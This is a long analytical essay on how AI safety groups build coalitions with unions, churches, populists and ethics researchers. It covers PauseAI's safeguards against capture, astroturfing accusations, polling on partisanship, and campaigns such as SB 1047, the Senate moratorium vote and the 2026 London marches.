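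People also use "coalition" for looser and tighter arrangements. In a one-off alignment, groups take the same position without pooling anything. CAIS called the signers of its statement on Anthropic a "rare coalition", but accelerationists and pause supporters who sign one text and then go back to opposing each other are only aligned. In a merger, organisations give up their separate leaderships and become one. A big-tent organisation is a single group that recruits people with many different grievances, so its members have to bargain with each other as coalition partners would.

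Whether groups form a coalition or a single big-tent organisation determines who can change the goal. A partner that dislikes a coalition's direction can leave with its name, staff and mission intact, but if newcomers outvote the founders of a big-tent organisation, the founders can't keep these if they leave.

### What makes coalitions form and last

Van Dyke and Amos group the causes under five headings: social ties, organisational structure, ideology and identity, the political environment, and resources.

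Existing ties help coalitions form, much as they help movements recruit. One study of Win Without War, an American coalition against the Iraq war, found that past collaborations and the connections of five activists explained which organisations joined. In Berlin, feminist organisations never allied with striking day care workers, partly because nobody in them had the links to make the strikers' case. The AI safety community recruits from a few narrow circles, so it probably has few members who could speak for it in a union branch or a congregation.

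Organisations that work on several issues join coalitions more readily than single-issue ones. A clear division of labour also helps, because a group can then send one person to meetings with authority to speak for it. PauseAI is still a single-issue organisation, but its division of labour has made it a better partner. Since December 2025 it has replaced a leadership group of about twenty people, who attended meetings in varying combinations, with a small paid executive team.

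Shared ideology is among the strongest predictors that a coalition will form, though there are exceptions. In the late nineteenth century, three American organisations campaigned together for pure food. Western farmers blamed big business in the East, temperance campaigners thought impure food gave people a taste for alcohol, and the National Consumers' League argued that women had to act because they protected the household. Jeffrey Haydu, who studied the campaign, concluded that these different reasons made a broader coalition possible. Van Dyke and Amos suggest that casual alliances can tolerate such differences, while partners who meet constantly and plan events together need more in common. An AI safety group could therefore lobby for one clause of a bill alongside almost anyone who wants that clause. Running a permanent joint office with religious opponents of superintelligence would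 be harder, since the partners would eventually have to discuss whether they would welcome a safe superintelligence.

A common threat can unite groups despite their differences, and the AI industry's super PACs may do that for critics of AI. But such a coalition may not outlast the threat. Many Democrats left the American antiwar movement after their party won the White House in 2008, because they had seen Republican leaders as the problem, and the coalition dissolved. A coalition united by dislike of one president or chief executive could end the same way.

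Coalitions also need spare money and time, and a large gap in wealth between partners causes trouble. The Ogoni people of Nigeria wanted indigenous rights and autonomy above all, but they played down these goals and emphasised environmental damage and economic exploitation to win the support of Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International. AI safety campaigners usually fear that allies will change their agenda, but some have far richer donors than a parents' group or a union branch, so the smaller partner may have more reason to worry.

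Researchers know much less about whether coalitions win. Paul Almeida compared campaigns against privatisation and austerity in El Salvador and Costa Rica and found that unions did better when they organised broad coalitions. But partners may prefer to join campaigns that already look strong.

### Bridging and extending a frame

Partners with different reasons still need to explain in public why they are working together. In 1986, David Snow and three colleagues described several ways for a movement to connect its frame with other people's concerns. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews the studies that followed. Frame bridging joins two compatible frames that nobody has yet connected. Frame extension widens a movement's frame to include issues outside its main interest because potential supporters care about them.

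Alex McCoy, then head of left coalition at Humans First, gave an example of bridging in an interview with Transformer. He called jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres the "symptoms" and said the underlying problem was a group of unaccountable investors and executives trying to concentrate power in their companies. Populists already blame billionaires who answer to nobody, and many people in AI safety already blame companies that race ahead without oversight. McCoy connects the two complaints by pointing out that they are about the same people.

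PauseAI's campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" is an example of extension, because it starts from fears about employment and leads on to catastrophic and existential risk. Da Rui and Fournes report that the French chapter brought in six partner organisations, held demonstrations in three cities and collected more than seventy testimonies. Supporters sent decision-makers an estimated 1,000 or more emails. These figures measure the campaign's activity and don't show how many people who came because of their jobs went on to care about extinction.

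The sociologists Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht proposed that a frame covering more problems can mobilise more groups, provided people see a plausible connection between the problems. Job loss is fairly clearly connected to loss of control, since an AI system that can do a manager's work depends less on the people who are supposed to supervise it. A data centre's water use has almost no connection to loss of control.

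When a movement extends its frame to include other groups' concerns, its members often quarrel over ideological purity and over who owns an issue. In the American labour movement of the 1860s to 1880s, ordinary members sometimes extended the frame in directions that their leaders disliked. Groups that agree about a danger can also fight over whom to blame. According to Benford and Snow, nuclear disarmament groups in the 1980s quarrelled over whether the main cause was runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or one of the superpowers. An AI coalition could easily have the same argument over whether to blame China or Silicon Valley.

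### Leicht's case against a popular movement

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, set out the fullest case against building a popular AI safety movement in September 2025, about two weeks before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. Part of his case is that protesters could discredit expert advocates, a claim that belongs with the evidence on radical and moderate groups. The rest has four premises:

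1. Useful policy demands will keep changing.
2. Nobody can easily see whether the movement is succeeding.
3. More popular causes will capture it.
4. Organised support will look like astroturfing.

Leicht expects demands to change because the technology does. A movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, would now have an unworkable demand. A small group of experts can revise its position quickly, but members of a mass movement may see the same revision as betrayal. Leicht compares this to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand but could not move them on to another. He thinks the modest measures that AI safety groups have favoured, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protection, are too small to rally anyone.

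Da Rui and Fournes agree that nobody marches for "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". PauseAI therefore demands only a pause and leaves most of the detail to policy organisations. Because the demand names no model or computing threshold, it can stay the same as the technology changes. Da Rui and Fournes also describe the pause as an instrument and promise to support a better one if it appears. That promise would be hard to keep, because PauseAI would have to persuade thousands of people who had joined for a pause to campaign for something else.

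A simple demand for AI regulation also lets legislators pass a law that does little for safety and still expect voters' gratitude, as Leicht points out. Policy organisations can reduce this risk by telling the movement's members which bills matter, as trade unions and environmental groups do with voting scorecards. But members then have to trust the experts' judgement, and people who joined because they distrust experts may refuse.

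Leicht argues that success in AI safety is hard to see because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths, and if seat belts don't reduce them enough, they can switch to speed limits while keeping the same goal. Some apparent victories in AI safety could even make things worse. If a company stops releasing its best models and uses them only internally, protesters may celebrate even though outsiders can no longer see the most dangerous systems.

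PauseAI has only a partial answer. It tracks participation, and da Rui and Fournes list warning signs for several kinds of failure, such as supporters starting to describe themselves in anti-technology terms. These measures show whether the movement is healthy, but not whether the world is safer. A defender of PauseAI could add that a pause is easier to check than most AI policies, because inspectors could look for large training runs. But a halt to visible training runs would be a poor measure of risk if companies were improving their algorithms or training in secret.

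### Capture and PauseAI's safeguards

The premise that people inside the movement take most seriously is that other causes could capture it. Leicht argues that anti-corporate feeling, discrimination and the environment are all close to AI safety, more popular and easier to turn into demands, so they will fill the gap when leaders struggle to find something safety-related for members to do.

McCoy replies that staying out of coalitions would not protect the safety agenda, because Congress will legislate on AI anyway and the constituencies that organise will shape what it passes. He told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". On this view, a safety group that avoids unions and parents' groups leaves other people to write the law.

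John Sherman, a former television producer who is president of the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks the community has to "take side roads to get to the destination". He told Transformer that AI safety is currently "islands" that need to be connected. He wants campaigners to approach anyone worried about their children, their job or a nearby data centre, and to recruit ordinary people to speak in their own communities.

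McCoy and Sherman make a good case that AI safety is weak on its own. They say less about how a campaign would recover if it were diverted from its main goal. Humans First changed early on from nonpartisan to conservative, which showed that even an organisation's basic political character can change quickly.

PauseAI has thought hardest about how to prevent this. As da Rui and Fournes describe it, PauseAI is a federation with several controls:

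- Every chapter adopts the same mission, values, public positions and messaging guidance. It may add to them but may not contradict them.
- Every member signs a code of conduct.
- Chapters use the PauseAI name under a licence that the global organisation can revoke. PauseAI is also taking control of the websites and social media accounts that chapters depend on, though it had not finished doing so when the essay appeared.
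- Local groups pass requests from regional media to their national chapter, and important ones go up to the global communications director.

The essay cites the citizens' assembly that closed the February march in London as evidence that a mixed crowd can stay focused. It says that people who had come because of AI's existing harms converged on the demand for a pause of their own accord. But this is the organisers' account, and the marchers who stayed for the assembly were probably the most sympathetic.

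A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated in a comment on the essay that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. He said the group works to keep its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction.

The charter can restrict PauseAI's message but not its members' priorities. If half the members mainly want protection for jobs, leaders can keep campaigning on extinction only as long as those members are willing to take part. A licence also cannot stop people from leaving and competing, and PauseAI US still campaigns under its old name despite the split. The safeguards should work fairly well against a rogue chapter but less well against a gradual change in who joins.

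### Do politicians need a constituency?

PauseAI accepts these risks because it thinks politicians will not act without a visible constituency. Da Rui and Fournes draw an analogy from Fournes's former career in quantitative finance. A fund manager can blame the market if she loses money when everyone else does, but her clients leave if she is the only one losing. Politicians are similarly exposed when they take up an unusual cause, and having many respectable supporters makes doing so safer.

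Da Rui and Fournes also concede that governments reached an international moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it, but they argue that companies and states have much stronger reasons to continue with AI than they had to clone people. That is plausible, and it implies that the need for a constituency depends on how much a policy costs the industry. An incident-reporting rule might pass through the inside game alone, but a halt to the most profitable work of the world's richest companies almost certainly would not.

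Leicht accepts that public support matters, but he thinks AI safety already has it and that organisers could spoil it. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht attributes much of that result to popular opposition that senators took to be genuine, voiced by figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year building a movement on the populist right, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the whole outcry as the donors' work.

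### The astroturfing charge

Leicht argues that a politician who hears from 5,000 people cares less about their votes than about the wider mood they may represent. Funding could weaken that signal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that concern about AI is widespread in her state. Without an organised campaign, there is a 60% chance that 5,000 letters would arrive if concern is widespread and a 5% chance if it isn't. The letters are 12 times as likely if concern is widespread, so they should raise her estimate to 75%. Now suppose a well-funded campaign would have an 80% chance of producing the same letters if concern is widespread and a 40% chance if it isn't. The letters are then only twice as likely if concern is widespread, so they should raise her estimate to just 33%.

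The calculation leaves out the votes. In a close race, 5,000 people who will vote on the issue of AI matter regardless of how they came to care about it, so Leicht's argument is weaker for marginal seats than for safe ones.

He was right to predict the accusation. In July 2026, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) made it on the conservative site Townhall. In September, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Welborn, 2026) shared a post from another conservative site about a march of a few dozen people in San Francisco. The post treated their custom T-shirts and "carefully curated message" as signs that the movement was not grassroots. In October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper,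 alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign for a government-mandated slowdown. It described a network of political action committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups.

The T-shirts are very weak evidence of astroturfing, since any small group can print them. Wang's description of a network is more serious, because AI safety organisations do share donors, staff and friends, and CAIS did incubate Humans First. But people who agree with each other coordinate in every political cause, and astroturfing also requires deception, either about who is paying or about whether the public feeling exists.

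Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the accusation for their own reasons. Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors AI companies, also concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to bring AI risk to the public's attention and that they deserve scepticism. The accusation could be true despite the industry's motives for promoting it, and even if it is true, public concern could still be genuine.

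Besides being open about their funding, campaigners can protect themselves from accusations that donors bought their support by working with organisations that have their own members. A critic would struggle to portray PauseAI as a movement bought by donors. Da Rui and Fournes say it had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, and its French chapter has more than a hundred paying members. However, PauseAI's essay asks donors for as much as $3.5 million a year.

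### Leicht's alternative

Leicht would replace a single AI safety movement with a mix of narrow organisations, each able to speak credibly for one group or issue. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that supported laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Other groups could represent workers worried about automation or artists worried about copyright. A group with a narrow purpose is harder to capture, and a scandal in one group does less damage to the others. Together these groups would resemble the pure-food campaigners, who wanted overlapping laws for different reasons.

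The plan does not address loss of control. Artists have an obvious interest in copyright and parents in child safety, but no profession or age group has a special interest in preventing human extinction. Narrow groups could win all their campaigns and still leave the most dangerous systems unregulated. Some group would still have to push for rules on those systems, and it would need to find supporters.

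The plan may also be more open to the charge of astroturfing than Leicht allows. He sees an advantage in the public not identifying these groups as mainly about safety. If safety donors funded them without disclosing it, critics would have a better case than they have against PauseAI, whose purpose is clear from its name. The arrangement is defensible if an artists' group consists of artists who set its agenda and it names its donors.

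Leicht and his critics disagree less than they seem to. His objections apply most strongly to a big-tent organisation and much less to a coalition in which a safety group keeps its own members, name and demand. McCoy argues that AI safety needs allies, but that does not require a big tent. Leicht and his critics still disagree about whether AI safety should have a mass membership of its own.

### Would a broad coalition make AI partisan?

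Many people in AI safety fear that public campaigning will make AI a partisan issue. If one party adopts AI safety, the other may reject it, and any rules the first party passes will then last only until the next change of government.

The best experiment so far found little sign of this. For the preregistered study *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about how AI and automation would affect jobs and the economy, or to a control group that read no statement. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and chose whether to support an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org.

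In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those figures, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The statements tended to weaken people's existing beliefs. Pessimists responded most to the optimistic statement, and optimists to warnings about jobs. Among people willing to sign something, the optimistic and balanced statements moved support towards the balanced petition. Battiston and colleagues conclude that political messages about AI reduce polarisation, which they define as the share of people choosing the optimistic or pessimistic petition. They found similar results in all three countries and no significant difference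 by political ideology. However, the statements increased polarisation in some groups, including people over 65 and people whose jobs are highly exposed to AI.

This is only partly reassuring for a coalition. The pessimistic statement, the closest to a campaigner's message, made people want government action but did not make them more willing to sign. It also did no more than the other statements to raise support for regulation, redistribution or education, which fits Leicht's warning that general worry does not turn into support for the right policy. A follow-up with 2,991 of the participants about two months later found no lasting effect on policy preferences.

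The experiment also leaves out the most likely cause of polarisation, which is that voters often take their view of a new issue from politicians they already support. Its statements came from a fictitious politician, and Battiston and colleagues deliberately avoided any resemblance to a real leader. A speech about AI by Donald Trump or Bernie Sanders could divide people even if the same words from a stranger would not. The study was also about jobs, not extinction, and took place before the AI super PACs and street campaigns of 2025 and 2026.

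More recent polling suggests that American voters had not divided by party as of June 2026. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The institute, which favours regulation, designed the poll itself.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% |
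| Mandatory safety standards, over no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | 84% | 83% |
| A formal review before release | 64% | 66% |
| Export controls on AI software and hardware | 61% | 72% |

The sample included only about 339 Republicans, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. On the off switch and the rule about smarter-than-human AI, respondents agreed or disagreed with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. The question about standards was a harder test of support because respondents had to choose between two policies.

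Those forced choices are less encouraging for PauseAI. Voters preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%, although they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Similarly, 57% wanted to ban data centres locally when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative came with safeguards, including job protections. A coalition could therefore attract people by opposing a data centre and lose many of them once a company offered safeguards. The AI Policy Institute also found only 55% support for the international coordination on AI that PauseAI's treaty depends on, well below its figures for domestic rules.

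In Britain, the most promising shared frame is about wealth. *What the UK public thinks about AI* presents a survey by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, for which YouGov collected data from a weighted sample of 2,774 adults in November and December 2025. One question asked people to choose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth. Reining in billionaires won by 63.5% to 27.1%, with support from 90% of Green voters, 62% of Labour voters and 55% of voters for Reform UK, the right-wing populist party. Conservatives split almost evenly, with 47% for reining in billionaires and 49% for supporting business.

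The report calls this the only frame it tested that bridges the divide between Green and Reform voters. But the choice, as the report describes it, did not mention AI. The result shows that many people on both sides dislike the power of billionaires, but a campaigner still has to persuade them that an AI law is a good way to curb it. The two groups also disagree about particular billionaires. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, had a favourable rating from 44% of Reform voters and 3% of Green voters. A leaflet about Musk would therefore probably not unite them, though one about billionaires in general might.

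People who agree on who is to blame may still disagree about the remedy. *What the UK public thinks about AI* suggests that anxious voters who still trust the state to act tend to move to the Greens, while those who don't tend to move to Reform. A new regulator with strong powers would appeal more naturally to the first group. The survey cannot establish that trust causes the difference, and one of the report's examples counts against that explanation. Extreme distrust of the government on AI was lower in Scotland than in the East Midlands, but Reform's support had risen more in Scotland.

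Attacking concentrated wealth would be a particular problem for the AI safety community, because its largest donor, Dustin Moskovitz, is a billionaire. A union can do it with money from its members' dues, but if a safety group did it with Moskovitz's money, critics would probably point that out.

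## Alliances AI safety groups have made

AI safety groups have already worked with trade unions, churches, populist conservatives and climate activists, so there is some evidence on whether the fears about coalitions are justified. They have had more trouble working with researchers who study the harms AI already causes, even though those researchers might seem their most natural partners.

### AI ethics researchers

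The quarrel became bitter in March 2023. The first footnote of the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on that paper replied within days. They said the letter ignored harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power in a few firms. They called it dangerous to "distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".

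In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had just left Google to warn about the technology, told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less existentially serious than the prospect of AI systems taking over. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, replied that Hinton had given little support to Gebru and others when they raised alarms inside Google. That autumn, before Britain's summit on AI safety, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter complaining that the government had shut out the people AI affected most and was preoccupied with remote existential risks. The signers included the British and American union federations, the TUC and the AFL-CIO.

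*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a complaint from each side. Ethics researchers make the "distraction argument", that talk of catastrophe diverts talent and money as well as public attention. Some engineers make the "scoping argument", that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague to build into a model. The fields also rely on different evidence. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI ethics gained momentum when systems already in use began to cause visible, documented harm, while AI safety grew out of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments about systems that did not yet exist. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) adds that financial interests and rivalry explain only part of the dispute.

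Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics by mapping who had co-written 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Overall, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. The share was lower for each field alone, at 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, because a collaboration between the fields counts in each field's total but only once in the combined total. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the overall share rose to 90.7%, so the links between the fields depend heavily on a small number of people.

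The divide is less complete than it looks from these numbers. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, and about half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics. The study used a language model to rate how directly each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. It classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Only 32 tried to discredit the other side, and 59 attempted "critical bridging", which means working on shared problems while being open about disagreements. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright (1.48% against 0.34%).

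"Disengaged" is a harsh word for some of this work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension, but their measure also counts papers on topics such as noisy data, whose authors had no reason to mention it. Much of the silence is probably due to specialisation. The papers that do discuss the tension largely agree that competition between companies undermines safety precautions and that public oversight needs real authority to work, which suggests an alliance could form around these points.

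So far, the ethics institutes have mostly organised with partners other than AI safety groups. In July 2025 the AI Now Institute helped launch a joint statement opposing the Trump administration's approach to AI. Its signers include Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, the research group Data & Society, and consumer, disability and environmental organisations. Two other signers, the Economic Security Project and its Californian arm, campaign against concentrated economic power and had already worked with AI safety groups on a bill.

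### California's SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Encode, Economic Security California Action, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored it. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties.

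People who were not worried about extinction also had reasons to support the bill. It protected whistleblowers and proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and small companies an alternative to the largest firms. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it.

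In August Wiener accepted amendments that removed a proposed state agency for advanced models and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The amendments addressed industry objections, so the safety groups lost more of their original demand to AI companies than to their allies.

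Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The industry's lobbying may have mattered more than these objections, but the second resembles a criticism ethics researchers had been making, that AI safety neglects how people use ordinary systems. Newsom might have found it harder to make that argument if prominent ethics researchers had campaigned for the bill.

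The coalition stayed together after the veto. Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored the successor bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it keeps the whistleblower protections and a version of CalCompute. The sponsors gave up the earlier bill's liability rules and the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down.

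### The Senate vote of 99 to 1

A looser alliance won a much bigger victory in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the clause, as did unions, child safety campaigners and a group of Republican governors. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lobbying group close to the AI safety community, worked against it in Washington. Steve Bannon attacked it on his show *War Room*, which helped turn it into a dispute among Republicans, who controlled the Senate.

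Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had her own reasons for concern about the moratorium. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she had long campaigned for children's safety online. On 29 June she agreed with Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, to shorten it to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. Critics pointed out that even the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to delete the moratorium.

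Senators were less strongly opposed to the moratorium than the margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted to delete it once it was clearly going to fail. It is also unclear how much credit AI safety groups deserve, since governors and attorneys general had an interest in protecting their states' powers and might have defeated the moratorium without help.

The abandoned compromise shows the weakness of this kind of alliance. It offered Blackburn much of what she wanted but almost nothing to AI safety groups, since it had no exemption for state laws on catastrophic risk, such as the bill that became SB 53. If the exemptions had been better drafted, she might have accepted them, and the safety groups would have lost their most useful ally. The alliance didn't require its members to give anything up, but they also hadn't promised to hold out for each other's laws. The victory was also incomplete,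 because in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration and Coalition

The Future of Life Institute then tried to unite many of the same groups around a programme of their own, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). A mixed group drafted it in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans in January 2026. It contains 33 principles under five headings.

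The signers are unusually varied. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's 4 March announcement, names the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Individual supporters included Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Whittaker, who had sharply criticised Hinton in 2023, also signed.

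AI ethics institutes are still largely missing from the declaration. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of 42 organisations, including ControlAI and PauseAI, but not those of AI Now, Data & Society or the Distributed AI Research Institute. It does display the logos of the Economic Security Project and Ekō, a campaigning group that also signed AI Now's statement. SAG-AFTRA and the Economic Security Project had links to the SB 1047 campaign, which fits the finding that past collaboration helps new coalitions to form.

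The Future of Life Institute and its coalition partners each accepted demands that were not their own. Unions and Christian leaders endorsed a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The institute endorsed principles on family bonds, religious practice, data rights and corporate bailouts, which have little to do with its original purpose. A principle against legal personhood for AI may add to the unease that some in the AI safety community already feel about the "pro-human" label.

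Signing committed the signers to little, because they agreed only with "the spirit" of the principles. A teachers' union that signs a document about children, jobs and superintelligence has not promised to spend its members' money on stopping superintelligence. The institute's polling is similarly limited. Hardin reports that 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, but few people would say the opposite.

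The Future of Life Institute has returned some of the unions' support. In May 2026 it signed a letter asking Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) shows that the AFL-CIO Tech Institute was one of the letter's four leaders. The Future of Life Institute signed only after the letter had gone to Congress, so this was a modest favour, but it is an example of a safety group backing a labour demand as well as asking unions to back its own.

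The declaration is closer to a one-off alignment than a coalition, since its signers did not pool staff or money by signing. The Pro-Human AI Coalition is a separate and more permanent body, with a chief executive, an executive director and more than 50 member organisations. Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, co-founded it with four others. One of them, Frank McCourt, founded Project Liberty, which aims to give people more control over their data. The Future of Life Institute has a seat on the coalition's steering committee, as do the philanthropic Omidyar Network and Mila, the AI research institute that Bengio founded.

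The coalition wants AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair". It plans to coordinate policy work, test messages and cooperate with countries other than the United States and China. It also wants to design its own "AI stack", the layers of technology that make up an AI system, and to increase demand for better products. These last two goals give technology organisations and investors a reason to take part, but they move the coalition away from groups like PauseAI, which want companies to stop building more powerful systems. The coalition's published plans do not yet include a result that outsiders could measure.

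### Fight for the Future and the October walkout

In September 2026, several people inside AI companies made new statements that campaigners could use. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his former colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that he thought there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Amodei called for slower progress, and Sam Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI.

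Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI surveillance and warfare, responded on 14 September with *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). The group's director, Evan Greer, accepted that the technology was dangerous but refused to trust the "self-interested billionaires" who were saying so. She said unregulated AI threatens human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself". She wanted legislators to listen to independent experts and affected communities, and to address both existing and future harm.

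In 2023, Gebru and her co-authors treated talk of an apocalypse as a distraction, while Greer treated it as a reason to regulate the companies. One statement cannot show that digital rights groups in general have changed their position, but it suggests that distrust of the industry need not prevent an alliance on AI safety. Safety groups would have to show that they are independent of AI companies, which is difficult for those whose staff, friends or donors have ties to Anthropic.

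Fight for the Future and many AI safety researchers also disagree about policy on open-source models. Fight for the Future wants rules that do not undermine these models or strengthen the largest companies. The researchers worry about open models because developers cannot recall them after release. The two sides could agree on independent oversight of the largest companies and still oppose each other on a bill that restricts the release of open models.

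Irreplaceable, which organised the walkout on 20 October, united some of these groups behind a single demand, "Freeze AI Now". KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded the organisation, which launched in August. Irreplaceable listed 18 partners for the walkout, including the climate group Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United, Women's March and Food & Water Watch. Three of them, Humans in Control, Evitable and Stop the AI Race, campaign mainly on the dangers of advanced AI.

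The walkout's partners covered a narrower political range than the March declaration's. Only three organisations were on both lists (Evitable, Public Citizen and the women's rights group UltraViolet), and the walkout's list has no prominent conservative or religious organisation. With fewer political differences to manage, the partners could agree on a much stronger and simpler demand, but a Republican legislator would find it easier to dismiss them as left-wing. In early September, two politicians on the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, had already introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

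Turnout was small in San Francisco, the only place with a good count. KQED found about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office there and reported activity in 50 cities and college campuses, but gave no national total. If every site had drawn as many people as San Francisco, about 1,200 would have taken part. The real number could be much higher or lower, since the protests probably varied in size. The walkout therefore shows that many organisations were willing to endorse a freeze, but it is much weaker evidence of how many of their members would leave work for one.

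### London's marches

The clearest case of a safety group organising with a group concerned with present harms is the London march of 28 February 2026, which brought together PauseAI and Pull the Plug. PauseAI wanted the chief executives of AI companies to support a pause in principle. The group explained on its event page that they would have to pause only if everyone else did, with independent auditors checking each company and country. Pull the Plug wanted legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. Both groups got something they cared about, since the march carried PauseAI's demand past the companies' offices and ended with an assembly.

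The organisers were open about their differences. Pull the Plug's co-founder Frieda Lurken told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" and that people did not have to choose between them. At least some of the new allies adopted the shared demand. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer who relies on technology for her creative work summed up the day by writing, "We were asking for a pause."

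Another marcher, sayyesdono, complained in a personal blog post, *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, that speakers had exaggerated AI's powers, and called their "doomer" rhetoric the worst possible basis for a popular front. This is another form of the distraction argument. To people who think current AI is overrated, warnings that it may take over sound like free advertising for the companies.

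Reports of the turnout vary widely. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote that thousands came, but PauseAI (2026) claimed just over 300. Transformer reported Pull the Plug's own figure of 500 for the whole day, including the assembly. Organisers rarely underestimate their own crowds, so a few hundred is much more credible than thousands.

PauseAI grew quickly in the autumn. Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands of people had signed up to its British campaign within days of the September warnings. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, recalled that only two people had come to its first protest in 2023. Huck describes one volunteer, Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who paused her degree because she thinks AI could cause extinction within two years, and who helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned.

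This growth does not fit easily with the message tests in which extinction came last. But those tests compared short texts, while in September people heard researchers at the companies say they feared for everyone's lives, so the speaker may have mattered more than the message.

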